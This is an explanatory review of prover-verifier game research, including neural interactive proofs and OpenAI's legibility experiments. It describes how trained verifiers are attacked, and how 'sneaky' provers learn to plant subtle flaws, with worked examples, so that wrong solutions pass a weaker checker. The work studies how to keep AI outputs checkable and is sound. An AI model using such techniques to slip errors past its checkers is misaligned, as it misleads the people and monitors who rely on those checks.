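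Economists have studied the same situation. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analysed a sender who commits to a way of revealing information to a rational receiver. They showed that revealing nothing is optimal when the sender's payoff is concave in the receiver's belief, which roughly means that a drop in belief lowers the payoff more than an equal rise increases it. The prover's payoff under log loss has this shape. Raising the verifier's probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the prover's loss by 0.59, but lowering it to 0.1 increases the loss by 1.61.

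A different payoff would not necessarily make the prover honest. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants convictions can design an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent, despite knowing exactly how the investigation works. So a prover that moved first and earned a fixed reward for each acceptance could still gain by mixing false claims with true ones.

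When the prover and verifier networks move simultaneously, a good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it. The prover gains nothing by sending better messages if the verifier ignores them all, and the verifier gains nothing by paying attention to noise, so neither can do better unless the other changes too. Economists call this a "babbling" equilibrium.

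### Why it helps if the verifier goes first

The central theorem covers the two versions in which the verifier commits before anyone knows the problem. In both, a pair of strategies is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if it is a complete and sound protocol. The proof assumes that there is a check, v*, that is complete and sound with no error.

For one direction, suppose the verifier uses v* and the prover sends valid proofs. The verifier is always right, so its loss is zero. The prover gets every true claim accepted, and no other strategy would get a false one accepted. Neither can improve, so the pair is an equilibrium.

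For the other direction, suppose the verifier commits to a strategy that is incomplete or unsound. If it is incomplete, the verifier will be wrong or unsure about some true claim whatever the prover sends. If it is unsound, some message makes the verifier accept a false claim, and the prover, moving second, will find that message. Either way, the verifier's loss is above zero. If the verifier had committed to v* instead, the prover would have answered with valid proofs and the loss would have been zero. The original strategy was not the verifier's best commitment, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

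This argument doesn't work when both move at the same time, because if the verifier alone switches to v*, the prover won't necessarily start sending proofs.

The most important assumption is that v* exists, that the verifier network can represent it, and that it never errs. The theorem shows that the game rewards a sound check if one is available, but not that one is available for a particular task or that training will find it. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that assuming zero soundness error limits the theorem to problems in NP, and they later proved that equilibria and valid protocols can fail to coincide once the verifier may err. A newer variant in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), where one model solves the problem and another translates the solution for the verifier, has a similar theorem.

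The proof also assumes that the prover can find the best message for every input, even if that means exploiting an obscure loophole, which a real network may not manage. Every input must also occur with positive probability, because the verifier is not penalized for mistakes on inputs that never occur. The theorem therefore does not cover an adversary who can choose inputs from outside the training distribution.

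The log loss causes another technical problem. Against v*, the prover's loss is infinite on every false claim, so its average loss is infinite whatever it does, and sending proofs for true claims doesn't lower it. This problem disappears if the prover picks its message after seeing the input, because it can then treat each claim separately. It also disappears if the verifier's probabilities never reach zero. Anil and colleagues keep them above zero in training with label smoothing, a standard technique that discourages a network from becoming completely certain.

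### The binary erasure channel

An equilibrium is useful only if training can reach it. To analyze training mathematically, Anil and colleagues studied a small game they call the binary erasure channel. The input is again a random bit, "yes" is correct when it is 1, and the verifier sees only the token that the prover sends. The prover may send token 1 only if the input is 1, and token 0 only if the input is 0. It may send any other token, called an "erasure", on either input. Token 1 is therefore an unforgeable proof that the input is 1, and the networks only have to learn this.

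All the erasures work alike, so they can be treated as one token, 2. Suppose the prover starts by sending the revealing token half the time and a 2 the other half, and the verifier has adapted to this. The verifier then accepts a 1, rejects a 0, and accepts a 2 with probability 1/2, because a 2 is equally likely to come from either input.

On input 1, sending a 1 works every time and sending a 2 works only half the time, so the prover starts sending more 1s. On input 0, sending a 0 never works, so it sends more 2s. Suppose it now sends a 1 on 90% of the true claims and a 2 on 90% of the false ones. Only one in ten 2s then comes from a true claim, so the verifier lowers its probability of "yes" after a 2 from 0.5 to 0.1. This gives the prover even more reason to send a 1 on true claims, which lowers the verifier's probability after a 2 further. In the end, only a 1 convinces the verifier,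 and it treats a missing proof as evidence that the claim is false.

Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches this outcome in the simultaneous game. Their proof requires the prover to start with some positive probability of sending each permitted token, the verifier to learn much faster than the prover, and a small amount of smoothing to keep the verifier from becoming completely certain. The first condition matters because a prover that sent only erasures from the beginning could get stuck in the babbling equilibrium.

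If the prover moves first, it accounts for the verifier's reaction, which reverses its incentive on true claims. Every 1 it sends makes its 2s less credible, and it needs credible 2s for its false claims. Gradient descent then leads it to send only erasures. For the versions where the verifier moves first, the paper establishes only local convergence, from starting points already near the equilibrium.

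### Testing a frozen verifier

High accuracy during training is poor evidence that a protocol is sound. The accuracy depends on the prover that the verifier trained with, and the verifier may have learned only a feature of that prover's messages that happens to go with the right answer. If the prover in the erasure game always sends token 7 on input 1 and token 9 on input 0, a verifier that accepts 7s and rejects 9s will be 100% accurate. But token 7 is an erasure, so a dishonest prover could send it on input 0 too and get every false claim accepted, which is a soundness error of 100%.

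Anil and colleagues look for such weaknesses by freezing the verifier after training and attacking it in two ways. One attack continues to train the prover against the frozen verifier. The other leaves out the prover network and uses L-BFGS, a powerful optimiser, to adjust the message directly and raise the verifier's score for "yes". A frozen verifier can't learn to spot new signs that a message is misleading, and the attacker can use far more effort than the prover did in training.

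Training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium takes a lot of computation because it requires working out how the prover would respond to every change in the verifier. Anil and colleagues instead updated the networks in turn, which aims for a Nash equilibrium. Every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so they could look for a Nash equilibrium and then check whether it was a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium too. Attacking a frozen verifier provides this check because it approximates the best response of a prover that moves second.

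The experiment used the erasure channel with 16 tokens and a visual search task called FindThePlus. Each image is a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue pixels containing exactly one plus sign, three pixels across, which is either red or blue. The prover sees the whole image and argues that the plus is blue. Its message is a list of 32 numbers, which the verifier uses to choose which patches of the image to look at. The verifier sees only those patches and must judge the claim from them.

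The networks found a sensible protocol without anyone designing it. If there was a blue plus, the prover sent its location, and the verifier looked there and accepted. If there wasn't, the prover sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it.

For comparison, Anil and colleagues also trained pairs cooperatively, with a prover that always argued for the correct answer. The table shows the share of false claims that each frozen verifier rejected.

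| Task | Attack on the frozen verifier | Trained with the game | Trained cooperatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel | Further training of the prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Erasure channel | Optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | Further training of the prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | Optimised messages | 0.99 | 0.0 |

All the verifiers also accepted every true claim, so the cooperatively trained ones accepted everything. The scores must be specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which is the term in the paper's captions. The paper also calls them "precision", but that normally means the share of accepted claims that are true. Half the inputs were true claims, so a verifier that accepted everything would have a precision of 0.5, not 0. The score of 0.99 therefore means that optimised messages led the verifier to accept about one false claim in a hundred.

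The comparison is convincing evidence that an adversarial prover makes a difference. The exact scores are less informative, because the attacks also helped select the verifiers. On the erasure channel, training continued until the frozen verifier's scores reached 1. On FindThePlus, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and the paper reports the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. The scores therefore show what the game can produce, but not how reliably it does so. Anil and colleagues warn that a system deployed before training reaches an equilibrium might behave unexpectedly.

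In FindThePlus, the prover also learned to classify the images with about 80% accuracy before the game began, so that its first messages would be informative. This made the verifier less likely to ignore the prover and leave the pair stuck. However, training the prover fully on classification beforehand gave worse results.

### Attacks that the test can miss

On the erasure channel, a tester could determine soundness by trying all 16 tokens. FindThePlus has far too many combinations of images and messages to try them all, so the test has to rely on a search. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier might accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

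Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err, gives good reason to take that possibility seriously. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, re-tested several published defences for image classifiers with a stronger search than the original attacks used. Accuracy fell from 75% to below 10% for one defence and from 75% to zero for another. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that other researchers quickly show most proposed defences to be incorrect.

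Many of the earlier attacks had failed because they followed gradients, the directions in which a small change to the input most increases the error. Some defences leave a network with no useful gradient even though bad inputs still exist. Uesato and colleagues got around this with a method that tries random changes and keeps track of what works. Both attacks on the FindThePlus verifier follow gradients, so they could miss bad inputs for the same reason.

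One result in the same study is more encouraging for the prover-verifier game. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacks against itself, originally scored much lower than the other defences, at 47%, but its score did not collapse under the stronger search as theirs did. The game similarly trains its verifier against a prover that keeps searching for its mistakes, so the verifier's scores may hold up better than those of defences that only make attacks harder to find.

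## What is gained when a learned verifier can ask questions?

In the game that Anil and colleagues designed, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides from that alone. Hammond and Adam-Day let them take turns, so that the verifier can ask follow-up questions before it accepts or rejects, and call the result a neural interactive proof. They did this partly because, once the verifier may err, the one-message game can have equilibria that are not proof systems and proof systems that are not equilibria.

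### How the one-message game goes wrong

A valid proof system need not be an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day give an example in which x is a number from 0 to 3 and the claim is that x is odd. The verifier always accepts the message 1, accepts 2 with probability 5/8 and 0 with probability 3/8, and never accepts 3. An honest prover sends 1 when x is odd and 0 when it is even, so every true claim passes. A permitted prover has its best chance of passing a false claim when x is 2 and it sends 2, which the verifier accepts with probability 5/8. The completeness error c is therefore 0 and the soundness error s is 5/8, and the system is valid because their sum is below 1. But the honest prover could lower its loss by sending 2 when x is 2, so the pair is not an equilibrium. If the verifier could never be fooled, as in the earlier theorem, the prover would have nothing to gain by cheating.

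An equilibrium can also fail to be a valid proof system. The example printed in the paper for this direction contains a slip, because the prover has a better reply than the one assigned to it, but another example leads to the same conclusion. Suppose 98% of inputs are true claims of two common kinds, A and B, in equal numbers. A rare true claim, T, makes up another 1%, and a rare false claim, F, the last 1%. Once the prover has sent a suitable message, the verifier can follow one of three rules or choose among them at random:

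- Rule 1 accepts A, B and F.
- Rule 2 accepts A and T.
- Rule 3 accepts B and T.

A coin toss between Rules 2 and 3 gives a valid system. The verifier always accepts T, never accepts F, and accepts A and B half the time, so c = 1/2 and s = 0. However, the one-message game uses a loss averaged over inputs, which is lowest when the verifier follows Rule 1 with probability 96% and Rules 2 and 3 with probability 2% each. This verifier does very well on A and B, but it accepts the false claim F 96% of the time and the true claim T only 4% of the time.

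Repetition fixes the coin-tossing verifier's apparent disadvantage, which is that it rejects the common true claims, A and B, half the time. If it runs twenty rounds with fresh coins and accepts when any round accepts, its error on A and B falls to about one in a million, and it still never accepts F. Repeating the other verifier's check and taking a majority vote only makes its mistakes on T and F more likely.

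### A game about the worst case

Hammond and Adam-Day's questioning protocol, which they call nip, replaces average losses with worst-case ones. With c and s again standing for the largest errors on true and false claims, the losses are

- **Verifier:** L_v = c + s
- **Prover:** L_p = c − s

As in the one-message game, the prover's objective is to make every claim pass. In the example above, the coin-tossing verifier has a loss of 0.5 and the verifier with the best average has a loss of 1.92, so minimizing the verifier's loss now favors the valid system.

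The main theorem states that, for any problem that has a valid proof system, a prover and verifier form such a system if and only if they are at an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of this game.

The word "approximate" is important here because the theorem lets the prover fall short of its best possible loss by up to 1 minus the smallest value of c + s that any valid system achieves. The verifier gets a similar allowance. If the best system has errors that add up to 0.1, the prover's allowance is 0.9. To improve by more than that, a prover in a valid system would have to lower c by more than 0.9, because s is already the most that any prover can achieve. The new errors would still add up to at least 0.1, so the old ones must have added up to more than 1, and the system was not valid. Conversely, if the errors add up to 1 or more, the verifier can improve by more than its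 allowance. The argument treats s as the worst that any prover can cause, which in effect assumes that the prover in the pair already cheats as well as it can.

So the theorem comes close to restating the definition of a proof system in the language of games. In practice, it gives a trainer something to minimise. It also sets a severe standard for a network that always returns the same verdict on the same conversation. If one faulty program and one line of argument always fool the network, then s = 1 and the system is invalid, however accurate the network is on everything else.

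### Learning the worst case from a sample

Since a trainer has only a finite set of labelled examples, the simplest approach is to minimise the average error on them and hope that the worst case follows. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this works under two conditions:

- With enough examples, the worst error in the sample is close to the worst error over all inputs, for every strategy the players could use.
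- The strategy with the lowest average error on the sample also has a worst error there within some margin ρ of the best achievable.

The trained pair's worst-case error is then, with high probability, within about ρ of the best possible.

They show that the first condition holds if the error changes smoothly between nearby inputs and a finite number of small regions, each with some chance of being sampled, covers the input space. The trainer then needs at least one example from every region. If there are 1,000 equally likely regions, about 11,500 examples are enough to reach them all with 99% probability. If the rarest region has a probability of one in a billion, the same formula gives more than ten billion examples.

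Programs are a bad fit for the smoothness assumption. In the code experiment described below, the typical bug was a seven-character edit. If a verifier accepts both the correct and the buggy version of such a program, its probability of error goes from 0 to 1 over those seven characters. Hammond and Adam-Day call worst-case optimisation "inherently intractable" for extremely complex real-world problems, and they offer the theorem as a sketch of when such optimisation might be unnecessary.

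Their alternative is to add a third player, an adversary that picks one true claim and one false claim on which the verifier is most likely to err. They prove that the original game's equilibria correspond to those of the three-player game if the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last. The trainer no longer has to wait for a rare input to turn up in the data. But the adversary must be able to produce any possible input, and somebody must know the right verdict on each one it produces. For code, the adversary must find faulty programs that look correct and correct programs that look faulty.

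### Training a verifier to lead

Ordinary gradient descent updates the verifier's weights based on how its loss would change with those weights if the prover stayed fixed. When the verifier is a Stackelberg leader, the update must also account for how the prover would react.

A toy example shows how a verifier can gain by anticipating the prover's reply. Let v be how lenient the verifier is and p how much the prover cheats. The prover's loss is (p − v)²/2, so its best reply is to match the verifier's leniency, p = v. The verifier's loss is (v − 1)²/2 + p. If the verifier treats p as fixed, it settles at v = 1, the prover replies with p = 1, and the verifier's loss is 1. If it accounts for p rising with v, it settles at v = 0 and its loss is 1/2.

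For networks, the corrected gradient is

∇_v L_v − ∇_pv L_p · (∇_p² L_p)⁻¹ · ∇_p L_v.

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The rest estimates how the prover's best weights would shift in response to the verifier, and how that shift would affect the verifier's loss. If the prover also learns much faster than the verifier, so that it stays close to its best reply, this method converges with high probability to the neighbourhood of a local Stackelberg equilibrium, where neither player can do better through small changes.

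The middle factor takes the most computation because it is the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for every weight in the prover. For a prover with a million weights, which is tiny by present standards, the matrix would have a trillion entries. An approximation called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) replaces the inverse with the prover's learning rate, so the verifier anticipates only the prover's next step. LOLA may fail to converge, but blending it with a related method, LookAhead, restores local convergence to stable points.

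### A second prover, and keeping secrets

Hammond and Adam-Day extend the game in two ways. In the first, called mnip, the verifier questions two provers separately, as in the classical proofs for NEXP. The provers have the same loss and may agree beforehand on a plan and a source of random numbers. A similar theorem holds, and the verifier has to withstand any such pair of provers.

The other extension is meant to stop the verifier from learning more than the verdict. For example, outsiders who are allowed to question a company's model might use the answers to build a copy. The zero-knowledge version, zk-nip, adds two players on the verifier's side. One questions the prover and tries to learn something new from it. The other, a simulator, sees only the claim and the correct verdict, and tries to produce conversations with the same probabilities as the real ones. If the simulator succeeds,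 the questioner has learned nothing that it couldn't have generated without the prover.

The prover's loss then includes the largest gap between the real and simulated conversations. The prover must first do as well as it can in the original game and only then reduce leakage, because a prover that always sent the same word would leak nothing but would also prove nothing. Under the theorem for this version, an equilibrium is a valid zero-knowledge proof system, but such a system need not be an equilibrium.

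### Protocols and complexity classes

Hammond and Adam-Day list seven protocols with the class of problems each can handle in theory. The list includes debate and Merlin–Arthur classifiers, in which the verifier judges a piece of evidence without knowing whether a helpful or an unhelpful prover chose it. Merlin–Arthur classifiers correspond to the class MA, a version of NP in which the verifier may use randomness when checking the written proof.

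| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Exchange before the verdict | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-message game | 1 | 1 | One message | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | 2 | 1 | One message | MA |
| Debate | 2 | 1 | Many messages | PSPACE |
| Questioning (nip) | 1 | 1 | Many messages | PSPACE |
| Questioning two provers (mnip) | 2 | 1 | Many messages | NEXP |
| Zero-knowledge questioning (zk-nip) | 1 | 3 | Many messages | PSPACE |
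| Zero-knowledge questioning of two provers (zk-mnip) | 2 | 3 | Many messages | NEXP |

These classes describe ideal players that can use any strategy the definitions allow and have already reached equilibrium. A trained verifier is a single network, and training may never find the strategy that makes the protocol powerful, such as asking the questions about polynomials used to prove IP = PSPACE. Complexity classes also describe how the required work increases as inputs grow without limit, so a score on a fixed set of problems cannot place a trained prover and verifier in one.

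Even for ideal players, the table applies only to ordinary computations. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out that the classical interactive proofs do not carry over to computations that consult an oracle, such as a person's judgment.

### Ten thousand pairs of small graphs

In the first experiment, which used a problem with a known structure, Hammond and Adam-Day trained networks to decide whether two graphs were isomorphic. They generated 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points each, and half of the pairs were isomorphic.

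The verifier was deliberately weaker than the prover, and the gap could be measured with the Weisfeiler–Leman test. This test compares two graphs by labelling each point according to its neighbours, then updating the labels in rounds until the two graphs' labels differ or the test stops without distinguishing them. A graph neural network can carry out about one round per layer, and the verifier had two layers while the prover had five. About 70% of the non-isomorphic pairs needed more than two rounds, so a verifier working alone could be right on at most about 65% of all pairs.

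With the questioning protocol, the verifier learned to classify valid instances almost perfectly. The one-message game, debate and the two-prover version brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which is simple to solve by questioning. The verifier picks a random point in one graph, and if the prover can find a similar point in the other, the graphs are probably isomorphic. In the one-message game the verifier can't ask, and with several provers this method is harder to learn. The experiment is good evidence that networks can discover a useful question for themselves, but poor evidence that questioning beats the other protocols in general. Finding a similar point also doesn't prove that the graphs are isomorphic, since different graphs can contain points that look alike to a weak verifier.

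Across verifiers of different sizes, questioning a trained prover instead of a random one helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to use the answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found a similar pattern with language models: an extra round of debate helped a weakened judge more than a standard judge. Accuracy also jumped when the dataset reached 10,000 pairs. In the zero-knowledge version, larger penalties for leakage generally went with smaller gaps between real and simulated conversations.

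### Finding bugs in Python programs

In the second experiment, which was closer to practical use, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met a specification written in ordinary language. The problems came from APPS, a public collection of coding challenges with human solutions and test cases. For each of 4,877 problems, Hammond and Adam-Day took one correct solution and one with a subtle bug inserted by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They kept a buggy version only if it was still valid Python and failed at least one test.

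GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. In the questioning protocol, the prover was instructed to argue for acceptance whether or not the program was correct, in answers of at most 150 words. Training used eight rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the models held conversations about a tenth of the data, and the trainer kept those in which a model had earned its reward. It then fine-tuned that model from scratch on all the conversations kept so far.

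Every protocol modestly outperformed a verifier trained alone. The protocols that let the verifier question one prover or two did best, with accuracy gains of around 11%. They beat the other protocols by rejecting fewer correct programs, which improves completeness but doesn't show that questioning caught more bugs.

Hammond and Adam-Day also estimated how often the verifier fails systematically, because the theorem is not about average accuracy. They ran the verifier on each test program ten times and counted the programs it got wrong every time. A verifier that guessed at random would get only about one program in a thousand wrong all ten times, so a high count indicates systematic failure rather than chance. Most protocols had significantly fewer such failures than the verifier working alone, and the two-prover version had the fewest.

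The verifier working alone had become almost completely consistent, nearly always right about some programs and nearly always wrong about others. When it could ask questions, its verdicts on a given program still varied from run to run. Repeating a check helps only when the errors vary, because a majority vote can correct the verdict on a program that the verifier judges correctly in six runs out of ten, but not on one it always gets wrong.

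The count of blind spots is still much weaker than a worst-case guarantee. It covers only the test programs, whose bugs were all written by one model, and only the provers from training. Anil and colleagues attacked frozen verifiers, but Hammond and Adam-Day report no such attack, so their experiment does not show how the verifier would do against a prover trained specifically to beat it.

The verifier's questions may be one reason the gains were modest. In a sample conversation after training, the verifier asked how a program handled negative numbers, ties and a list with a single element. Each time, the prover gave a general assurance that the code handled the case, and the verifier accepted. These explanations were almost as hard to check as the program, whereas in the graph task the verifier could compare the prover's answer with the graphs. Asking for the value of each variable on one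 particular input would have given the verifier something more definite to check.

### When the training data favour rejection

The verifier working alone and the verifier in debates both ended up rejecting far too often. Hammond and Adam-Day traced this to expert iteration, which trains the verifier only on conversations where its verdict was right.

Suppose an untrained verifier accepts 20 of 100 correct programs and rejects 90 of 100 buggy ones. The trainer keeps the 110 conversations that ended in a correct verdict, and 90 of them (82%) are rejections. A model fine-tuned on these accepts even less often in the next round, which makes the data still more lopsided. In debates, the initial bias may come from the arguments, because one prover only has to point to a single flaw while the other has to defend every line.

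Their remedy, "stabilised" expert iteration, adds some conversations to the training data regardless of the verdict, and replaces any wrong verdict with the correct one. The share of conversations included this way starts at 80% and falls steadily to zero. In the example above, the first round would then have 84 acceptances and 98 rejections, making the data only 54% rejections.

The change greatly reduced the collapse and lowered the number of blind spots under every protocol, especially debate. The protocols' average accuracy changed little, rising for some and falling for others. The verifier working alone became much more accurate, probably because its training now resembled ordinary learning from labelled examples. The original gain of around 11% therefore came partly from comparing the protocols with a lone verifier that the original training method had held back.

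### How far the results reach

Neither experiment used the theory's recommended training method. The graph networks were trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, without the added adversary or the corrected gradient, and the language models used no reinforcement learning at all. The theorem about equilibria therefore can't explain the accuracy figures, and poor figures wouldn't be evidence against it. In slides for the 2025 ICLR conference, Hammond and Adam-Day wrote that there was "still much progress to be made on training algorithms", and they planned to study the effects of scale. They had tested only two tasks, and the language models they used are now far behind the best available.

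Letting the prover decide what to argue for is also untested. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that comparisons can make a single adviser look weaker than it is by forcing it to defend an answer it would not endorse. The questioning protocol forces the prover to do this on every buggy program. The verifier needs such opposition in training, but it also gives the prover practice at misleading its checker. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the same skill could be used to mislead people, and that their methods in their current form should not be taken as guaranteeing safety.

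No independent replication of either experiment appears to have been published by December 2026. The nearest follow-up is *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which Sedoc, Zhang and Foster had one language model question another about expert-level science problems. They trained neither model, and they claimed no formal soundness or completeness because either model could make mistakes in its role.

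## Does training language models as prover and verifier make their answers checkable?

In the games so far, the prover always argued for "yes" on a yes-or-no question. Most questions people ask language models have many possible answers, so the model has to find the right one and also write something that lets people check it. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted Anil and colleagues' game to such questions in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a large model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model could check, then tested whether people also found the solutions easier to check.

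The small model substitutes for a person. It can score far more solutions than people could, and the experimenter can make it weaker or stronger to test how large the gap in ability can be before the method fails.

### Soundness against one family of models

Let x be a problem, z a written solution that ends in an answer, and v(x, z) the verifier's score, from 0 for "wrong" to 1 for "right". A prover is checkable by a verifier if two conditions hold:

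- **Completeness:** on every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier scores it 1.
- **Soundness:** on every problem, the verifier scores 0 for any incorrect solution that a prover from the same model family could write.

Models in the same family have the same size, architecture and training method. Kirchner and colleagues argue that someone who takes answers only from one kind of model needs protection only from that kind. The condition therefore does not cover a larger model, or a person who edits a solution by hand. It is also hard to define precisely, because nobody can predict which wrong solutions a network of a given size could learn to write.

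Trained networks will not meet even these conditions exactly, so the experiment has weaker goals. The prover should be right on most problems, and the verifier should accept most of the prover's correct solutions and few of the incorrect solutions that a limited amount of adversarial training can find.

Kirchner and colleagues also prove a counterpart of the earlier theorem, in which complete and sound prover-verifier pairs correspond to verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria (where the verifier commits first). The proof lets the prover be any function from problems to solutions, so soundness here covers every possible solution. But the theorem doesn't require the solutions to be readable. As in the original game, readability depends on the verifier being too weak to solve the problems alone.

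### One round of the game

The training data were a public set of word problems plus 100,000 more that ChatGPT generated, all with known answers. Half of the problems went to the prover and half to the verifier, so the two never trained on the same one. A program marked each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. Each round then went as follows:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and trains on solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. It learns to score correct solutions above incorrect solutions to the same problem.
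2. The prover also starts from its original weights. For each problem, its prompt assigns it a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role at random. It writes a batch of solutions, the verifier scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.
3. The new prover's solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, join the data for the next round's verifier.

A single network plays both roles, and only the prompt differs. In the sneaky role, the network is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out. The weights are reset every round, so only the verifier's collection of examples changes between rounds.

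OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, shows how the sneaky solutions developed. In its example problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The multiplications in the round 3 solution are correct, so a verifier that had only learned to check arithmetic would accept it. To reject it, the verifier has to compare the solution with the problem.

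### The reward that worked and the one that didn't

A helpful solution should be correct and convincing, and a sneaky one incorrect and convincing. Kirchner and colleagues tried two main ways of combining these aims:

- The **correctness-gated** reward equals the verifier's score if the solution suits the role, and a fixed penalty of −2 if it does not.
- The **signed relative** reward first subtracts the batch's average score from each score. A solution with a below-average score gets −1 whether or not it is correct. One with an above-average score gets that relative score if it suits the role, and minus that score if it doesn't.

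Suppose the prover writes four solutions to a problem and their scores happen to average zero. (The numbers are invented.)

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed, helpful | Signed, sneaky | Gated, helpful | Gated, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.2 | −2 |
| Incorrect, convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.4 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −2 |
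| Incorrect, unconvincing | −1.3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.3 |

The theorem assumes that a prover earns more for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't. The gated reward meets this condition, but the signed reward does not, because it gives a helpful prover −0.5 for a convincing wrong solution and −1 for an unconvincing right one. Even so, training with the signed reward produced better provers and verifiers. With the gated reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell at first and did not rise steadily from round to round.

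The likely reason is that the gated reward let the two roles develop different styles. The sneaky prover quickly became almost always wrong but only slowly became convincing. If all the wrong solutions share a mannerism, the verifier can learn to spot it instead of looking for errors, like the verifier in the erasure game that accepted 7s and rejected 9s. Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a very small classifier to guess which role had written a solution. The classifier could tell the roles apart throughout training under the gated reward. Under the signed reward, it was almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance by the last. They caution that they may not have found the best settings for the gated reward.

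### The cost of fooling the verifier

Because the helpful and sneaky roles share weights in the game, the helpful role might hold the sneaky one back. Kirchner and colleagues therefore also attacked the verifiers from each of five rounds with new provers that played only the sneaky role. Two of the attacks, one using the signed reward and the other the gated reward, counted as successful once 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. A third attack maximised only the verifier's score and counted as successful if its prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

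Successful attacks generally took more training steps in later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. Against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the last of the five rounds.

Another test gave the verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, all from that round's helpful prover, and measured how often the solution the verifier rated highest was correct. This rate also rose over the rounds.

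So the game made the verifier harder to attack. We don't know how hard it would be for a determined attacker, because every attack tested involved training a prover on the verifier's scores. None used methods that search directly for text that breaks a model, which Kirchner and colleagues say a fuller evaluation should include.

### When the verifier is too weak or too strong

The game behaved similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but it failed at both ends of the range.

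When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. Asked for the age of Shawna's father, one such prover wrote a long preamble about introducing "useful notations", converted the ages into dollars and answered 385. A verifier this small may be unable to check the problems at all, in which case training would not reward the prover for writing coherent solutions.

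When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow, and the verifier did not get harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this happened because a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. A simpler reason may be that a verifier that can solve grade-school problems on its own doesn't need a readable solution. Poorly chosen settings could also explain the failures at either end of the range of verifier sizes.

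This result complicates using the method for people, because the gap between prover and verifier has to fall within a certain range, and a person has no training compute figure from which to calculate that gap. Researchers have to test directly whether solutions written for a small model also suit people.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

In the main human study, 75 contractors judged whether solutions were correct, with at most 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the starting model, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from a prover trained only to get the right answer. Contractors were randomly assigned a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, Kirchner and colleagues had 15,983 judgments.

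Training only for correctness made the solutions harder to check. They grew longer as the prover solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. OpenAI says people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones. The difficulty of checking increased most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

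By contrast, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly over the rounds. By the end, they did as well as on the starting model's solutions, even though the prover now solved far more problems. Its training had not used human judgments of clarity. This is the most important result of the experiment, because it means that some of what makes a solution checkable for a small model also helps people.

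However, the incorrect solutions in this study were the helpful prover's own mistakes. The evidence about deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten contractors with a one-minute limit became less accurate on sneaky solutions over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues admit that the pilot may be flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness as well as changes in the solutions could have lowered their accuracy, and practice could have hidden part of the decline.

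The paper's abstract presents this decline as a finding alongside the main study's results, without mentioning the flaw. The human rating of provers trained with a full-sized verifier also depends on the pilot, as does a comparison involving a version of the game with no roles, in which the prover simply maximised the verifier's score. That version made verifiers somewhat harder to exploit, but people became no better at judging the solutions.

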